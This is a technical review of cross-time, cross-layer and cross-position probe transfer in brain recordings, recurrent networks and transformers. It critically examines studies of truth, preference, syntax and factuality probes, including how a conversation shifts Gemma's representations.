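In *A predictive learning model can simulate temporal dynamics and context effects*, Liu, Tang and colleagues (2024) asked whether a network would develop the moving code that Gwilliams and colleagues had found in people listening to stories. Their model contained LSTM layers and had learned from 6,000 hours of audiobooks, without text or labels. It computed a vector of 512 numbers for every 10 milliseconds of sound and was trained to predict the vectors for the next 120 milliseconds.

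Phonemes lasted only 84 milliseconds on average but were decodable from 180 milliseconds before they began until 360 milliseconds after, so the model's vectors held information about several sounds at once. The matrix had a long diagonal band. With a threshold of 40% accuracy, a phoneme was decodable for more than 200 milliseconds, but no single decoder worked for more than 100. Always guessing the most common phoneme gives 11% accuracy. The first sound of a word also stayed decodable longer than later ones, as in the human data. The sound's spectrogram showed neither effect.

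A moving code for speech can therefore arise without any knowledge of words, and without training to keep sounds in order. Liu and colleagues conclude that the model acquired the code by learning to predict. Their comparison with the spectrogram doesn't establish this, because a spectrogram lacks both the model's architecture and its training. Even an untrained recurrent network transforms the trace of an earlier sound at every step, so its code could move too. Running the same analysis on the model before training would test whether the moving code depends on training.

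Phonemes could be decoded from the model well before they began, whereas studies of brain recordings have mostly decoded them only after their onset. Later sounds in a word could be decoded further in advance than the first sound, probably because the beginning of a word narrows down what can follow.

Liu and colleagues also questioned whether partial transfer between positions in a word is evidence that some of the code does not depend on position, as Gwilliams and colleagues had inferred. In the model, vowel decoders also transferred between positions, but they transferred best where the vowels sounded most alike. Across pairs of positions, transfer in the model correlated with transfer in the spectrogram at 0.97. Across pairs of contexts defined by neighbouring sounds, such as a vowel between two fricatives and one between a plosive and a nasal, the correlation was 0.60. Partial transfer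 may therefore reflect similar acoustics, and the brain data would need the same comparison with the spectrogram.

### Several mechanisms for one matrix

If a network reproduces a matrix, its mechanism is sufficient to produce that matrix, but the brain may use a different mechanism. Ghazizadeh and Ching (2021), in *Slow manifolds within network dynamics encode working memory efficiently and robustly*, trained thousands of recurrent networks on a single working memory task and found four distinct mechanisms among them, so success at the task evidently didn't determine how a network performed it.

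The dynamic code in the prefrontal cortex could come from efficient loading into an attractor, from an added input or, according to a recent proposal, from rotation. Ritter and Chadwick (2026), in *Efficient Working Memory Maintenance via High-Dimensional Rotational Dynamics*, optimised linear networks to distinguish stimuli after a delay despite constant noise. An attractor does this poorly because noise along the memory direction lasts as long as the memory and accumulates. During optimisation, a two-neuron network first became an attractor, then a feedforward network, and finally a network whose activity rotated. The feedforward and rotating networks both had dynamic codes.

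Ritter and Chadwick also found rotating activity in recordings from the monkey prefrontal cortex. A model like that of Stroud and colleagues, in which a feedforward connection feeds an attractor, matched how the coding directions changed over time but not the paths the activity followed. The coding directions determine much of the matrix, so one could hardly choose between the two models from the matrix alone. The assessment published with the article calls the evidence incomplete, partly because the networks were linear and the comparisons with other models were limited.

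Models are more informative when they fail, but a failure rules out only the version tested. The bump attractor could not reproduce the effect of a distractor until it received an extra input. Attractor networks in general produced little early change until Stroud and colleagues dropped the requirement of symmetric connections. Wang likewise argues in *50 years of mnemonic persistent activity* that attractor networks are compatible with firing that varies over time within a subspace.

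Stimulation could distinguish mechanisms that give similar matrices. In the two-neuron loading network, a push to neuron 1's activity early in the delay persists and changes the final memory. In a network whose activity rotates by 90 degrees before the response, the same push has moved to the other axis by the time of the response, so it does not affect a readout from neuron 1. In 2019, Parthasarathy and colleagues considered stimulation this precise unfeasible in monkeys. In an artificial network, a researcher can add the push directly to the activations, as Giulianelli and colleagues did.

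## Transformers: carrying a probe from one layer to another

Cross-layer transfer uses a transformer's layers in place of moments in time, but layers differ from moments. A text passes through the layers once, in a fixed order, and each layer has its own weights, whereas a recurrent network applies the same connections at every step. Running the same text again gives the same activations, so the scatter within a class comes entirely from differences between texts, not partly from noise as in brain recordings.

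The difference that matters most for transfer is that each layer adds to the residual stream instead of replacing it.

### Adding to a shared stream

As *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) sets out, each layer updates the vector *h* at a token's position by adding two contributions:

*h*(after) = *h*(before) + attention contribution + feed-forward contribution.

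Attention brings in information from earlier positions, while the feed-forward part works on each position separately. Both add their output to the residual stream, so the difference between two class averages after a late layer is the difference after an early layer plus whatever the layers in between have added to it. An early signal stays in the stream unless a later layer adds its opposite.

Suppose two classes are 2*s* apart after an early layer, where *s* is again the standard deviation of the scatter in each direction. Later layers add a second difference of 2*s* at right angles to the first, which turns the coding direction by 45 degrees. The table gives the predicted AUCs if the scatter stays the same and if it doubles.

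| Trained and tested | Scatter unchanged | Scatter doubles |
|---|---|---|
| Early, early | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| Early, late | 0.92 | 0.76 |
| Late, early | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| Late, late | 0.98 | 0.84 |

With the same scatter, the early probe performs as well on late activations as on early ones, even though the coding direction has turned. The late probe does worse on early activations because it also gives weight to a component that appears only later. If the scatter doubles, the asymmetry reverses and the early probe transfers badly.

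The scatter probably does grow in real models. *Intrinsic Structure* (2026) reports that the length of the residual stream vector increases with depth by a factor of 4.3 in GPT-2 small, 1.5 in Gemma-2-2B and 4.4 in Qwen3-8B-Base. If every activation grew by the same factor, the AUC would stay the same. Growth harms transfer when later layers add unrelated content along the directions the probe uses. Growth also makes an early signal less influential inside the network. Each layer first rescales its input to a standard size, so the direction of the vector matters far more than its length (*The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation*, 2026). If a contribution stays the same while the whole vector grows fourfold, its share falls to a quarter of what it was.

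According to *Massive Activations Are Architecturally Robust* (2026), a few coordinates also grow to thousands of times the median, usually at the first token or at a delimiter such as a full stop, and act like constants that hardly depend on the text. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) traces them to one layer and reports that they keep their size and direction in later layers. Carrying a probe across that layer can add the same large number to every score, which leaves the AUC unchanged but can ruin accuracy, as the drift did in the cat and dog example.

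Such coordinates can also make two layers look far more alike than they are. Suppose one coordinate is 1,000 after both layers, and the rest of the activity has length 100 but points in unrelated directions at the two layers. The cosine between the two vectors is 0.99, although everything except one constant has changed. Subtracting each layer's average activation first avoids this.

### The tuned lens

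An early form of cross-layer transfer used the network's own decoder. A language model predicts the next token by multiplying its final activations by a matrix, the unembedding, which gives a score for every token in the vocabulary. In 2020 the blogger nostalgebraist applied this matrix to the activations of earlier layers in GPT-2, and the predictions gradually approached the final one from layer to layer. This "logit lens" worked poorly on several other models, where the top prediction was often just the input token.

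In *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023) suspected that earlier layers held useful information in a different format. For each layer, they learned a matrix *A* and a vector *b*, then applied the unembedding to *Ah* + *b* instead of *h*. The matrix can rotate and stretch the activations, and the vector can shift them. They trained both to reproduce the model's own final prediction, which made the lens less likely to learn anything the model had not. For one passage in GPT-Neo-2.7B, the tuned lens gave sensible predictions before layer 21, while the logit lens did not. The earlier layers therefore held information that the unembedding could not extract without this transformation.

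Belrose and colleagues also tested each layer's learned map on all the other layers of Pythia 12B. Maps usually transferred to nearby layers with little loss. Transfer was better between layers whose activations had more similar covariances (the rank correlation between loss and similarity was −0.78). It was worse from later layers to the first few than in the opposite direction. They link this asymmetry to two coordinates with very large variance that appear at layer 4.

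The asymmetry could also arise because early layers contain less information about the next token. The matrix compares each map's loss with its loss at the layer it was trained on, so a map trained on a late layer would have a higher loss at an early one even if the format were identical. Comparing its loss there with that of the map trained on the early layer would separate missing information from a changed format. The equivalent for neurons is to compare an off-diagonal score with the diagonal score at the same testing time.

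Good average transfer can also hide variation between texts. In *Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs*, Lawson, Farnik and colleagues (2024) trained a single sparse autoencoder on the activations from every layer. A sparse autoencoder learns a large set of directions, called features, and represents each activation vector as a sum of a few of them. Over 10 million tokens, individual features were active at many layers, but for any one token a feature was often active at just one. The researchers had expected a feature to switch on at some layer and stay on. The layer varied from token to token, much as the timing of a brain process varies from trial to trial. Applying the tuned lens maps first made little difference.

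A signal may still last beyond one layer. The autoencoder kept only the 32 strongest features for each vector, so a feature could drop out because later layers had added stronger ones. A linear probe might detect the weaker signal.

### How far do concept directions turn?

In *Geometric Evolution Maps*, Henry (2026) measured coding directions for 17 concepts, including sentiment, negation and certainty, in 29 language models. Each concept had about 250 pairs of sentences, with one sentence in each pair expressing the concept and the other not. Henry divided each model's layers into segments, each around a peak in the separation between the two groups of sentences. The directions at the start and end of a segment had an average cosine of 0.285, which corresponds to an angle of about 73 degrees.

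To see how much of this came from estimation error, Henry split the sentence pairs in half and compared the two resulting directions at the same layer. In seven models, their average cosine similarity was 0.970. But this check used the layer where the concept was easiest to separate, and estimates at the start of a segment are probably noisier.

Noise multiplies the true cosine by roughly the square root of the product of the two split-half cosines. If the split-half cosine at the start were only 0.5, the true cosine between start and end would be about 0.41, or 66 degrees. The split-half cosine at the start would have to be about 0.08 for noise to explain the whole difference, so noise may exaggerate the turn but is unlikely to account for all of it.

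The average also depends on where the segments begin and end. Directions turned less in shorter segments, so dividing the same layers into more segments would raise the average cosine without any change in the model. The Gemma-2-2B result also warrants caution because its split-half cosine was only 0.760.

Henry's figures use the absolute value of every cosine, so they cannot show a reversal. A direction that flipped completely would score 1, the same as one that had not moved. A change of sign between layers would be meaningful because the labels are the same at every layer, although Henry argues that the sign only reflects which group of sentences one labels positive. For two classes two standard deviations apart, the expected AUC across layers is 0.66 with a cosine of 0.3 and 0.34 with a cosine of −0.3.

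A low cosine also does not mean that an early probe would fail at later layers. If later layers add a component 3.4 times as long as the original signal and at right angles to it, the cosine falls to 0.285 even though the original signal is intact. Whether the early probe still works then depends on how much the scatter along its direction has grown. Henry compared directions but did not test probes across layers.

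Henry also proposed that a concept's direction settles at the end of its segment and that researchers should take their probe from there. The evidence for settling is limited. The average cosine between the supposedly settled direction and the next layer's direction was 0.828, excluding segments that end at the model's last layer, which have no next layer to compare with. That is a turn of about 34 degrees in one layer, compared with about 45 degrees per layer within segments.

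A control experiment also counts against treating this point as special. Henry removed the concept's direction from the activations and measured how well the two groups of sentences could still be separated at the final layer. Removal just after a segment reduced the separation more than removal at its peak in 341 of 493 combinations of model and concept. But removal after a segment happens later, which leaves the network fewer layers to rebuild the signal. When Henry compared the same number of layers at matched depths, removal after the segments reduced the separation more in only 263 of 493 cases. That is about what chance would produce, so the advantage came from depth rather than settling.

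Concept directions can rotate together from one layer to the next, which preserves the relations between concepts. Oskin (2026), in *Off-Axis, On Purpose*, trained small 12-layer models and found that concept directions turned by about 29 degrees per layer. A single rotation, estimated from the activations without using the concepts, predicted their directions at the next layer with an R² of 0.93, compared with 0.76 when assuming the directions stayed the same. This resembles the monkeys' memory for locations, where the distances between responses stayed similar while the activity changed.

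A layer can turn a coding direction by adding to it. Adding a component at right angles to the direction and 0.55 times as long turns it by 29 degrees. How well a probe transfers over many layers depends on whether the turns continue in the same plane. After six layers, the cosine between the original and final directions would be −0.99 if they did and about 0.45 if each turn went in a new direction. The first case would look like a reversal in the matrix, even though each layer turned the direction by only 29 degrees.

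Across the last few layers of Oskin's models, where the final prediction forms, the best-fitting rotation explained only 38% of the change. Most of the resulting activity was new, so a probe for the model's answer could fail in early layers because the answer is not there yet, rather than because it has a different format.

### Truth and surface features

How similar truth probes are across layers can depend on what the true/false label measures. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (Poulis, Crovella and Terzi, 2026) trained a probe at each layer of several models to distinguish true from false statements. For simple facts, such as which country a city is in, the probes' weights pointed in different directions at early layers and became more alike at later ones. The weights converged less for arithmetic and for statements that required counting. The paper compared layers only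 by the cosines between probe weights, so it didn't measure how well a probe trained at one layer works at another.

Poulis and colleagues also found AUCs close to zero when they trained a probe on statements like "The city of Paris is in France" and tested it on negated ones like "The city of Paris is not in Australia". They trained and tested the probe at the same layer, so these AUCs don't indicate a reversal between layers. In layers 4 to 10 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the probe ranked nearly all the negated statements the wrong way round. From the middle layers on, it ranked them correctly.

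One explanation is that the early probe detected whether the city and country belong together. A matching pair makes an ordinary statement true and a negated one false. A cross-layer matrix made only from ordinary statements could therefore suggest a stable code for truth even if the early probe was detecting something else. Testing on both kinds of statement would show whether the early probe was detecting truth or only the match.

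### A reversal in Greek word order?

In *Late Transformer Layers Recode Syntax Canonically*, Zacharopoulos, Tsoukala and colleagues (2026) claim a reversal across layers. Greek speakers can say "the teacher that the student likes is leaving" with either "the student" or "likes" right after "that", and grammatical endings make the meaning clear in both cases. The researchers gave 128 such sentences to Llama-Krikri-8B, a 32-layer model adapted to Greek, and trained probes to distinguish the usual order from the less common verb-first order.

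Decoding was best in the middle layers and fell towards chance in the last ones. Probes trained on layers 5 to 19 transferred widely within that range. But a probe trained on layers 20 to 31 together and tested on earlier layers classified 99.3% of the verb-first sentences as "usual". Zacharopoulos and colleagues conclude that the late layers recode word order towards the usual form.

The 99.3% is much less informative than it sounds, because the probe also called 98.0% of the sentences with the usual order "usual". Its accuracy was 49.3%, about chance. The researchers argue that a simple loss of information would not produce such a strong bias towards one answer. But it could if the baseline also drifted between early and late layers, which is likely because the activations grow so much.

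The AUC was also significantly below chance, which is better evidence because drift common to both classes can't explain it. The inversion may have been fairly weak. If the scores in both classes were normally distributed with equal spread, the two percentages would imply an AUC of about 0.39. This estimate is rough because it depends on the few sentences that the probe did not classify as "usual". The pattern also appeared with 1,024 sentences and in two variants of the model, so it is probably not an accident of the original sentences.

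Even a reliable inversion would not show that the coding direction in the network reversed. For each sentence and layer, the probe used only the mean, variance, skewness (how lopsided a distribution is) and kurtosis (how heavy its tails are) of the activations. A probe trained on these summaries can reverse while one trained on the activations themselves continues to work.

Suppose only two coordinates carry word order. After an early layer, verb-first sentences are higher by 3 on the first coordinate and lower by 2 on the second, so their mean activation is higher. Later layers subtract another 2 from the second coordinate for these sentences, which makes the differences 3 and −4. Their mean activation is now lower, so a probe trained on the early layer that uses the mean ranks the sentences in the wrong order. But the two coding directions are only 19 degrees apart (a cosine of 0.94).

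Zacharopoulos and colleagues also note that the weights on all four statistics change sign around layer 22. This fits the inverted AUC, but it is based on the same summary statistics. Weights can change sign without any change in the signal, and they are less reliable in late layers, where there is little to decode. The researchers acknowledge that they did not intervene in the network to test their explanation. A more direct first step would be to train probes on the full activations and keep the signs of the cosines between layers.

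### Preferences that transfer and preferences that matter

Perfect transfer between layers shows only that a probe can use the same format in both layers, and the network itself may not use that format. The fullest evidence on this difference comes from *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues, 2026), which studied how language models choose between tasks.

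Researchers gave Gemma-3-27B many pairs of tasks, such as a maths problem and a writing request, and let it choose which to complete. From these choices they calculated a score for how much the model preferred each of 6,000 tasks. They then trained linear probes to predict the scores from the activations at the token that ends the user's message. The predictions correlated with the scores of new tasks at 0.87, and at 0.83 when the tasks came from a topic left out of training. A probe trained on the output of a separate text-embedding model did worse, so the content of the tasks alone is unlikely to explain the result.

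In a sweep through the model's 62 layers, probes could already partly decode preferences at layer 2, with a correlation of about 0.6. Decoding improved gradually and was best at layer 32. Gilg and colleagues also tested every probe on the other layers and found that the layers formed an early block and a late block. Probes from the late layers transferred well to one another, but transfer between early and late layers was poor. The cosines between the probes' weights showed the same division, with the early probes almost at right angles to the late ones.

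The researchers then steered Gemma by adding the probe's direction to the activations for the words of one task and subtracting it from those for the other. At layer 23, this raised the chance that Gemma chose the first task from about 1% with the strongest steering against it to 99% with the strongest steering towards it. Random directions of the same size had no effect. The researchers chose the exact range of strengths after seeing the results, but an effect this large does not depend on that choice.

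In another experiment, they ran the same two tasks in the opposite order and copied the activations at the end-of-message token into the original run. If those activations encoded the choice, copying them should change the model's answer. The table shows where each effect occurred.

| Finding in Gemma-3-27B | Layers |
|---|---|
| Early block of similar probe directions | 2–17 |
| Late block of similar probe directions | 29–59 |
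| Best decoding | 32 |
| Strongest steering through the words of the tasks | 17–26, with a peak at 23 |
| Copying the end-of-message activations changes more than half of choices | 28–34 |

The best layer for steering comes before the best layer for decoding. This makes sense if information moves from the words of the tasks to the end of the message between those two layers. By layer 32, the end of the message contains a good summary of the preference, but changing the words of the tasks at that layer may be too late to affect it.

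The layers after 35 show most clearly that layers can share a format the network has stopped using. Preferences can still be decoded there, and probes transfer well between these layers. But copying the activations at the end of the message has almost no effect on the choice, and steering through the words of the tasks no longer works either. The code remains in the residual stream because nothing has removed it, but the network apparently no longer uses it for this decision. A large square in a cross-layer matrix can include many such layers.

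Gilg and colleagues describe the late block as one stable axis and say their main experiments act on it. But the steering experiment used a probe from layer 23, before the late block begins. Its success shows that a direction at layer 23 can affect the choice, but doesn't show that the format shared by the later layers can.

Steering also shows that changing a direction can alter the choice, but not that the direction is necessary for it. When the researchers removed the probe's direction from every token, even at layer 23, Gemma made the same choice in 98% to 99% of pairs. Other directions must have carried enough information to make the choice.

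Pushing along a direction can change the model's choice even if removing that direction does not. Suppose the choice depends on the sum of five equal signals, each favouring task B by 1. Removing one signal leaves 4 in favour of B, so the choice stays the same. Pushing one signal by 4 towards A at A's words and by 4 away from B at B's words changes the sum by 8, so it favours A by 3. The real push may have been similarly large. Gemma's residual stream has 5,376 dimensions, so an average direction accounts for about 1.4% of the vector's length, and the strongest push was 6%, or about four times as much.

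Further probes support the idea of several overlapping signals. Gilg and colleagues removed the first probe's direction, trained a new probe on what remained, and repeated the process. Each new probe predicted preferences almost as well as the first on topics seen in training. Only the first probe generalised well to topics left out of training, so the others may have relied on signals specific to certain topics.

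In the control for the removal experiment, removing a random direction unexpectedly changed more choices than removing the preference direction, with agreement between about 75% and 97%. Gilg and colleagues suggest that random directions may disturb parts of the activity that the model depends on. The very large coordinates described earlier could explain how. If one coordinate is 5,000 times the size of a typical one, removing a random direction changes every other coordinate by about the size of a typical activation. A trained probe probably gives such a coordinate little weight, so removing the probe's direction would do less damage. If this is right, random directions are a poor baseline here, and a fairer control would use directions that also avoid the large coordinates.

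The gap between decoding and steering was even larger in a second model, Qwen-3.5-122B. A probe at layer 38 predicted preferences with a correlation of 0.946, higher than the 0.874 at Gemma's steering layer. But steering changed the probability of choosing a task by only 0.06, compared with 0.94 in Gemma. Steering up to 40 times more strongly raised the change to at most 0.17.

The test on Qwen was too limited to show that the model holds its preferences in a format it doesn't use. It was a small pilot with ten pairs of tasks at six layers, and those layers missed the most promising depths. Steering worked best in Gemma between 27% and 42% of the way through the network, but the researchers tested Qwen at 25% and 50% and nowhere in between. Qwen is also a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only some of its feed-forward components, and Gilg and colleagues note that steering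 along a single direction tends to be weaker in such models.

The steering direction may matter too. Gilg and colleagues steered along the probe's weights, which may not match the coding direction. In the earlier two-neuron example, steering along the best decoder's weights would also push the second neuron, which carried no signal. With thousands of correlated activations, a probe could predict preferences accurately and still point mostly along directions that have little effect on the model's choice. To test both explanations, one could steer Qwen along the difference between its average activations for preferred and less preferred tasks, at the depths that the pilot skipped.

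## Transformers: carrying a probe across token positions and through a conversation

Researchers can also train a probe at one token position and test it at another within the same layer. Token positions are ordered, like the moments of a trial, but a transformer keeps the vectors of all earlier positions and can draw on them through attention. A recurrent network has to carry everything it needs forward in its current activations.

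In the earlier example, "The keys on the table over there are", the LSTM that Giulianelli and colleagues studied had to keep track of the fact that "keys" is plural while it processed "table". A transformer can leave that information at the position of "keys" and retrieve it when it predicts the verb. A probe at "table" might then score at chance even though the network can still retrieve that information.

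Positions also differ in their token and in what the model uses their vector for. The vector at "keys" mainly has to represent that word, while the vector at "there" has to help predict the verb. When a probe fails at a new position, the information may be missing there or encoded in another format. The position may also hold a different variable, such as the answer the model is about to give rather than a property of the text.

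As with layers, if a probe fails at a new position, training a new probe there can show whether the information is missing. If the new probe works, either the format or the variable has changed. To find out which, researchers need texts in which the original variable and the new one have different values.

A new probe's success does not show that the network uses the information. In *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026) gave networks with random weights a list of nine sentences and added a large vector to the activations of one sentence. Probes at a later, unaltered token identified that sentence 31.5% of the time just after the list and 21.5% of the time after another 256 tokens, compared with 11% for guessing. The networks were untrained, but attention still carried a trace of the change to later tokens. Rubin and colleagues also found that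 fixed probes did worse when the wording or numbering changed, but caution that the drop does not mean the information was absent.

### Reading a text and answering a question about it

*Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) illustrates how differently two positions in one prompt can behave. Laubrock showed six language models German texts and asked whether a human or an AI had written each one. The study compared each pretrained base model with its post-trained version, which had been trained further to act as an assistant. Laubrock transferred authorship probes between the two versions at the same position, but not between positions.

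The probes transferred with little loss at the positions of the text itself, where *d′* fell on average by at most 0.15 at any depth. Many of these probes were at their maximum score, so the short chat messages, which were harder to classify, are a better test. The largest loss for those messages was 0.16.

At the last position of the prompt, where the model forms its answer, the loss grew with depth. In the upper third of the network, the loss averaged between 0.7 and 1.9. A loss of 1 lowers an AUC of 0.92 to 0.76.

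New probes trained at this position in the post-trained models could still decode authorship, so much of the failure came from a change in how the models encoded it. But in four of the six model families, the new probes did worse than the base model's probes on at least one set of texts, by up to 0.90. So post-training also removed some of the information, or at least made it harder for a linear probe to find.

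Laubrock also copied activations between versions of two of the models, using summaries of textbook chapters. From layer 14 of 32 onwards, copying the activations at positions after the text carried over the difference in the models' answers, but copying those of the text itself did not. The text's activations could still matter, because later positions may already have taken information from them by that layer, as in Gemma's choices between tasks. In one of the models, the text's activations carried part of the difference up to layer 12.

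A probe can even reverse its ranking with no change of model, layer or position. When Laubrock trained probes on newspaper articles and tested them on chat messages, the median *d′* was between −0.46 and −0.60, which corresponds to an AUC of 0.34 to 0.37, so features that marked AI writing in the articles marked human writing in the chats. Probes trained on the chats ranked the articles in the right order, but only weakly. The formula for *d′* would give the same sign in both directions of transfer if the texts scattered in the same way in both collections, so the scatter probably differed too.

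### After a chain of thought

Many models write out a chain of thought, a series of reasoning steps, before they answer. *Trust, but Don't Verify* (Pradhan and Goley, 2026) tested whether a signal from the prompt is still present after this reasoning. The models read a workplace discussion in which four sources disagreed about a number, such as the share of customers a company keeps. One source described either a suitable statistical method or an unsuitable one full of technical jargon.

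Pradhan and Goley trained probes at the last token of the prompt to tell these two cases apart in one subject area, then tested them on another. The average AUC was 0.83 in Qwen 32B and 0.92 in OLMo 3.1. At the token after the chain of thought, the averages were only 0.64 and 0.71, respectively. The researchers conclude that the models' deliberation gradually weakens the signal.

They describe applying the same probe at the later position but don't report retraining one there, so either a weaker signal or a changed format could explain the result. If the subject areas share one coding direction and the scatter stays the same, the drop in Qwen could come from losing 62% of the signal or from a 68-degree rotation of the coding direction with no loss. For OLMo, the figures are 61% and 67 degrees.

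The probes also read layer 8, which the researchers chose because transfer was best there before the reasoning began. After the reasoning, the information might be easier to decode at another layer. Even if the later vector no longer contains the information, the model can still attend to the description of the method.

### Who did what to whom

In *A Bag of Concepts?*, Dawlah, McMillin and colleagues (2026) used probes to find out whether a person in a sentence was doing something or having it done to them, as in "The doctor treated the nurse" and "The nurse treated the doctor". They trained the probes on two pairs of nouns, such as doctor and nurse, and tested them on a third, such as driver and passenger.

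At the noun's own token, accuracy on the new pair of nouns was between 59% and 64% in three models. At the end of the sentence it was 28%, although probes trained and tested on the same pair reached about 98% there. Each probe was tested at the same position where it was trained, so the result does not mean that the code for roles reverses between the noun and the end of the sentence.

Dawlah and colleagues attribute the inversion to their test setup because the inversion appeared in every part of the activations they examined. The labels may be the cause. At the end of the sentence, nothing marks which of the two nouns the researchers chose as their target, and the vector may represent "the doctor acted" along a direction specific to doctors and nurses. A probe's accuracy on drivers and passengers would then depend on which of them is the target. Switching the target from the driver to the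 passenger would turn an accuracy of 28% into 72%. At the noun's own token, the label always refers to the current word, so it means the same thing for every pair.

### Timing within a word

Speech models process short frames of sound instead of written tokens. In *Deep Speech Representations Track Word Timing along a Low-Dimensional Circular Trajectory*, Naowarat, Tang and Goldwater (2026) averaged the activations of ten trained models over many words of the same duration. In two dimensions, the average traced nearly a full circle from the beginning of a word to its end. The angle reflected the fraction of the word that had passed, so the activity moved around the circle more slowly during long words. Earlier research had found the same pattern in one of these models, HuBERT, and in recordings from people listening to speech.

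The circle is compatible with a stable code, although it may look like the moving code that researchers have proposed for speech in the brain. It is an average over all words, and motion that all words share does not affect the direction that distinguishes one word from another.

Averages can also suggest a regularity that single words lack. HuBERT showed a weaker circle even before training, so Naowarat and colleagues tried to find individual word boundaries by detecting when a rotation was complete. Only the trained model tracked individual words reliably. On a score that penalizes both missed and false boundaries, their best method reached 66% with the trained model and 17% with the untrained one.

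### Where to read the truth of a statement

The statement "The city of Riga is in Latvia" becomes true or false only at the word "Latvia". Most truth probes read a statement only at its last token, which is often the full stop. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad, 2026) argues that this wrongly assumes the network always carries the truth value forward to that token.

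They tested 16 models on true statements, false statements, and statements about invented things, such as a city that does not exist. When they applied last-token probes to every token and used the highest score to classify the statement, performance dropped substantially. The probes produced confident classifications at words like "the" and "city", which came before any claim. Their own probe, sAwMIL, learns which tokens are informative and can also classify a statement as neither true nor false. It worked about equally well on the last token and on whole statements, and it transferred best to new topics.

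The last token may still carry the truth value despite the drop. A probe trained only on that token was not trained to stay neutral on others, and when the highest score is taken, any token can cause an error. Another last-token probe, which also had a "neither" option, performed about as well as sAwMIL when both read only the last token. In steering tests, pushing the activations along a direction from one last-token method affected the models' predictions almost as much as using sAwMIL's direction, with standardized effects of 0.41 and 0.44.

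The evidence is therefore strongest against using a last-token probe at other positions. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad tested only single statements, so their results do not show how either kind of probe would behave late in a conversation.

### Factuality over the course of a conversation

In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) wrote yes/no questions, such as whether sound can travel through a vacuum, and gave Gemma 3 27B each question followed by "Yes" and, separately, by "No". They trained a logistic regression to tell factual answers from non-factual ones using the activations at the answer word, which completes the claim.

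To test the probe throughout a conversation, they added a question and answer after each turn. They always applied the probe to the same kind of token in the same role, so a change in the token's role could not explain a failure.

They summarized the results with a margin score,

margin = Σ [*φ*(*q*, *a*⁺) − *φ*(*q*, *a*⁻)],

where *φ* is the probe's score, *q* a question, and *a*⁺ and *a*⁻ its factual and non-factual answers. A positive margin means that factual answers score higher overall, and a negative one means that the ranking has flipped. Shifts common to both answers cancel out, as a drift does in the AUC. Half the questions have "Yes" as the factual answer, so a mere preference for "Yes" contributes nothing. But the margin is a sum, so a few extreme questions can outweigh many others.

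The first probe was trained on questions asked with no prior conversation. Lampinen and colleagues then told the model that it was "opposite day", meaning it should give the opposite of the correct answer, and included two examples. The margin became negative, even for questions about basic science. The margin also changed sign for a probe that separates ethical from unethical answers.

The first probe may have detected which answer the situation called for, which is normally the factual one. Let *F* be the part of the coding direction that reflects the facts and *B* the part that reflects the expected answer, with the two at right angles. The difference between factual and non-factual answers is *F* + *B* on an ordinary day and *F* − *B* on opposite day. The product of these two vectors is

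(*F* + *B*) · (*F* − *B*) = |*F*|² − |*B*|²,

so with simple noise the probe inverts if *B* is longer than *F*.

For their main experiments, the researchers trained the probe on both ordinary and opposite-day questions. In the example, this cancels *B* and leaves *F*. But it can't remove a component that agrees with the facts in both training situations but not in some other situation.

They then replayed two conversations as if Gemma had taken part in them. In one, from an earlier paper, a model discusses its own consciousness. In the other, a model describes the spiritual power of chakras and eventually calls itself a god. In both, the margin stayed roughly the same for generic questions but became negative for questions about the conversation's topic.

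Gemma's own answers changed in a similar way. The table shows the percentage that were factually correct by the researchers' labels.

| Questions | No conversation | Opposite day | After consciousness conversation | After chakras conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General facts | 99.0 | 11.8 | 95.0 | 95.0 |
| The model's identity | 90.0 | 26.7 | 86.7 | 63.3 |
| Consciousness | 86.4 | 45.5 | 36.4 | – |
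| Chakras | 77.8 | – | – | 0 |

The labels for consciousness are disputable because "No" is labeled as the factual answer when someone asks Gemma whether it has subjective experiences. The chakras conversation is a clearer case.

The flip was similar when Gemma produced the conversation about consciousness itself instead of replaying someone else's words. When two copies of a model argued about whether they were conscious, the margin swung back and forth depending on which side was speaking. Science fiction stories changed the margin much less, even one in which a language model of the same name becomes conscious.

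The change was also partly reversible. Lampinen and colleagues added one exchange to the chakras conversation, in which the user announced an evaluation and the model criticized its earlier replies. The margin for chakra questions moved partway back towards the facts, but the margin for generic questions unexpectedly fell.

The flips appeared in every layer where the researchers could reliably decode factuality, starting about a third of the way through the network. They were somewhat weaker in the 12-billion-parameter version of Gemma and mostly absent in the 4-billion one. Qwen3 14B showed the opposite-day flip, but it answered the consciousness questions at chance even without a conversation, so the researchers could not test it on the rest.

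### Did the code change, or the content?

A negative margin could mean that the code reversed. The model would still represent the chakra claims as false, but the direction that used to represent "true" would now represent "false". Alternatively, the direction may have kept its meaning while the model came to treat the claims as true in this conversation. The probe would then detect this correctly and be scored as wrong only because the researchers labeled the claims false. The LSTM's decoders probably fell below chance after the misleading noun for a similar reason.

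The generic questions are strong evidence against a general reversal, because they kept their ranking in the same context, at the same kind of token and with the same probe. Gemma's wrong answers about chakras also suggest that the content changed. Lampinen and colleagues favour a role-play explanation, in which the representations fit whatever part the model is playing. This would explain why the margin swung with each speaker in the argument, even if the model still knew the facts.

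The code could still have reversed for a single topic. Retraining the probe on the disputed questions would not settle this, because the new probe would point the opposite way whether or not the code had reversed. A better test would add questions on the same topic that have the same answer in the role as in fact, such as whether the word "chakra" comes from Sanskrit.

| Questions after the chakras conversation | If the code reversed everywhere | If it reversed for this topic | If only the content changed |
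|---|---|---|---|
| General facts | Flip | Hold | Hold |
| Chakra claims on which role and facts disagree | Flip | Flip | Flip |
| Chakra claims on which role and facts agree | Flip | Flip | Hold |

The existing consciousness data would allow a first version of this test. After the conversation, Gemma still answered 36.4% of the consciousness questions in line with the researchers' labels. If only the content changed, the margin should have stayed positive mainly for that 36.4%. The same comparison would help with preference probes when a model takes on different personas.

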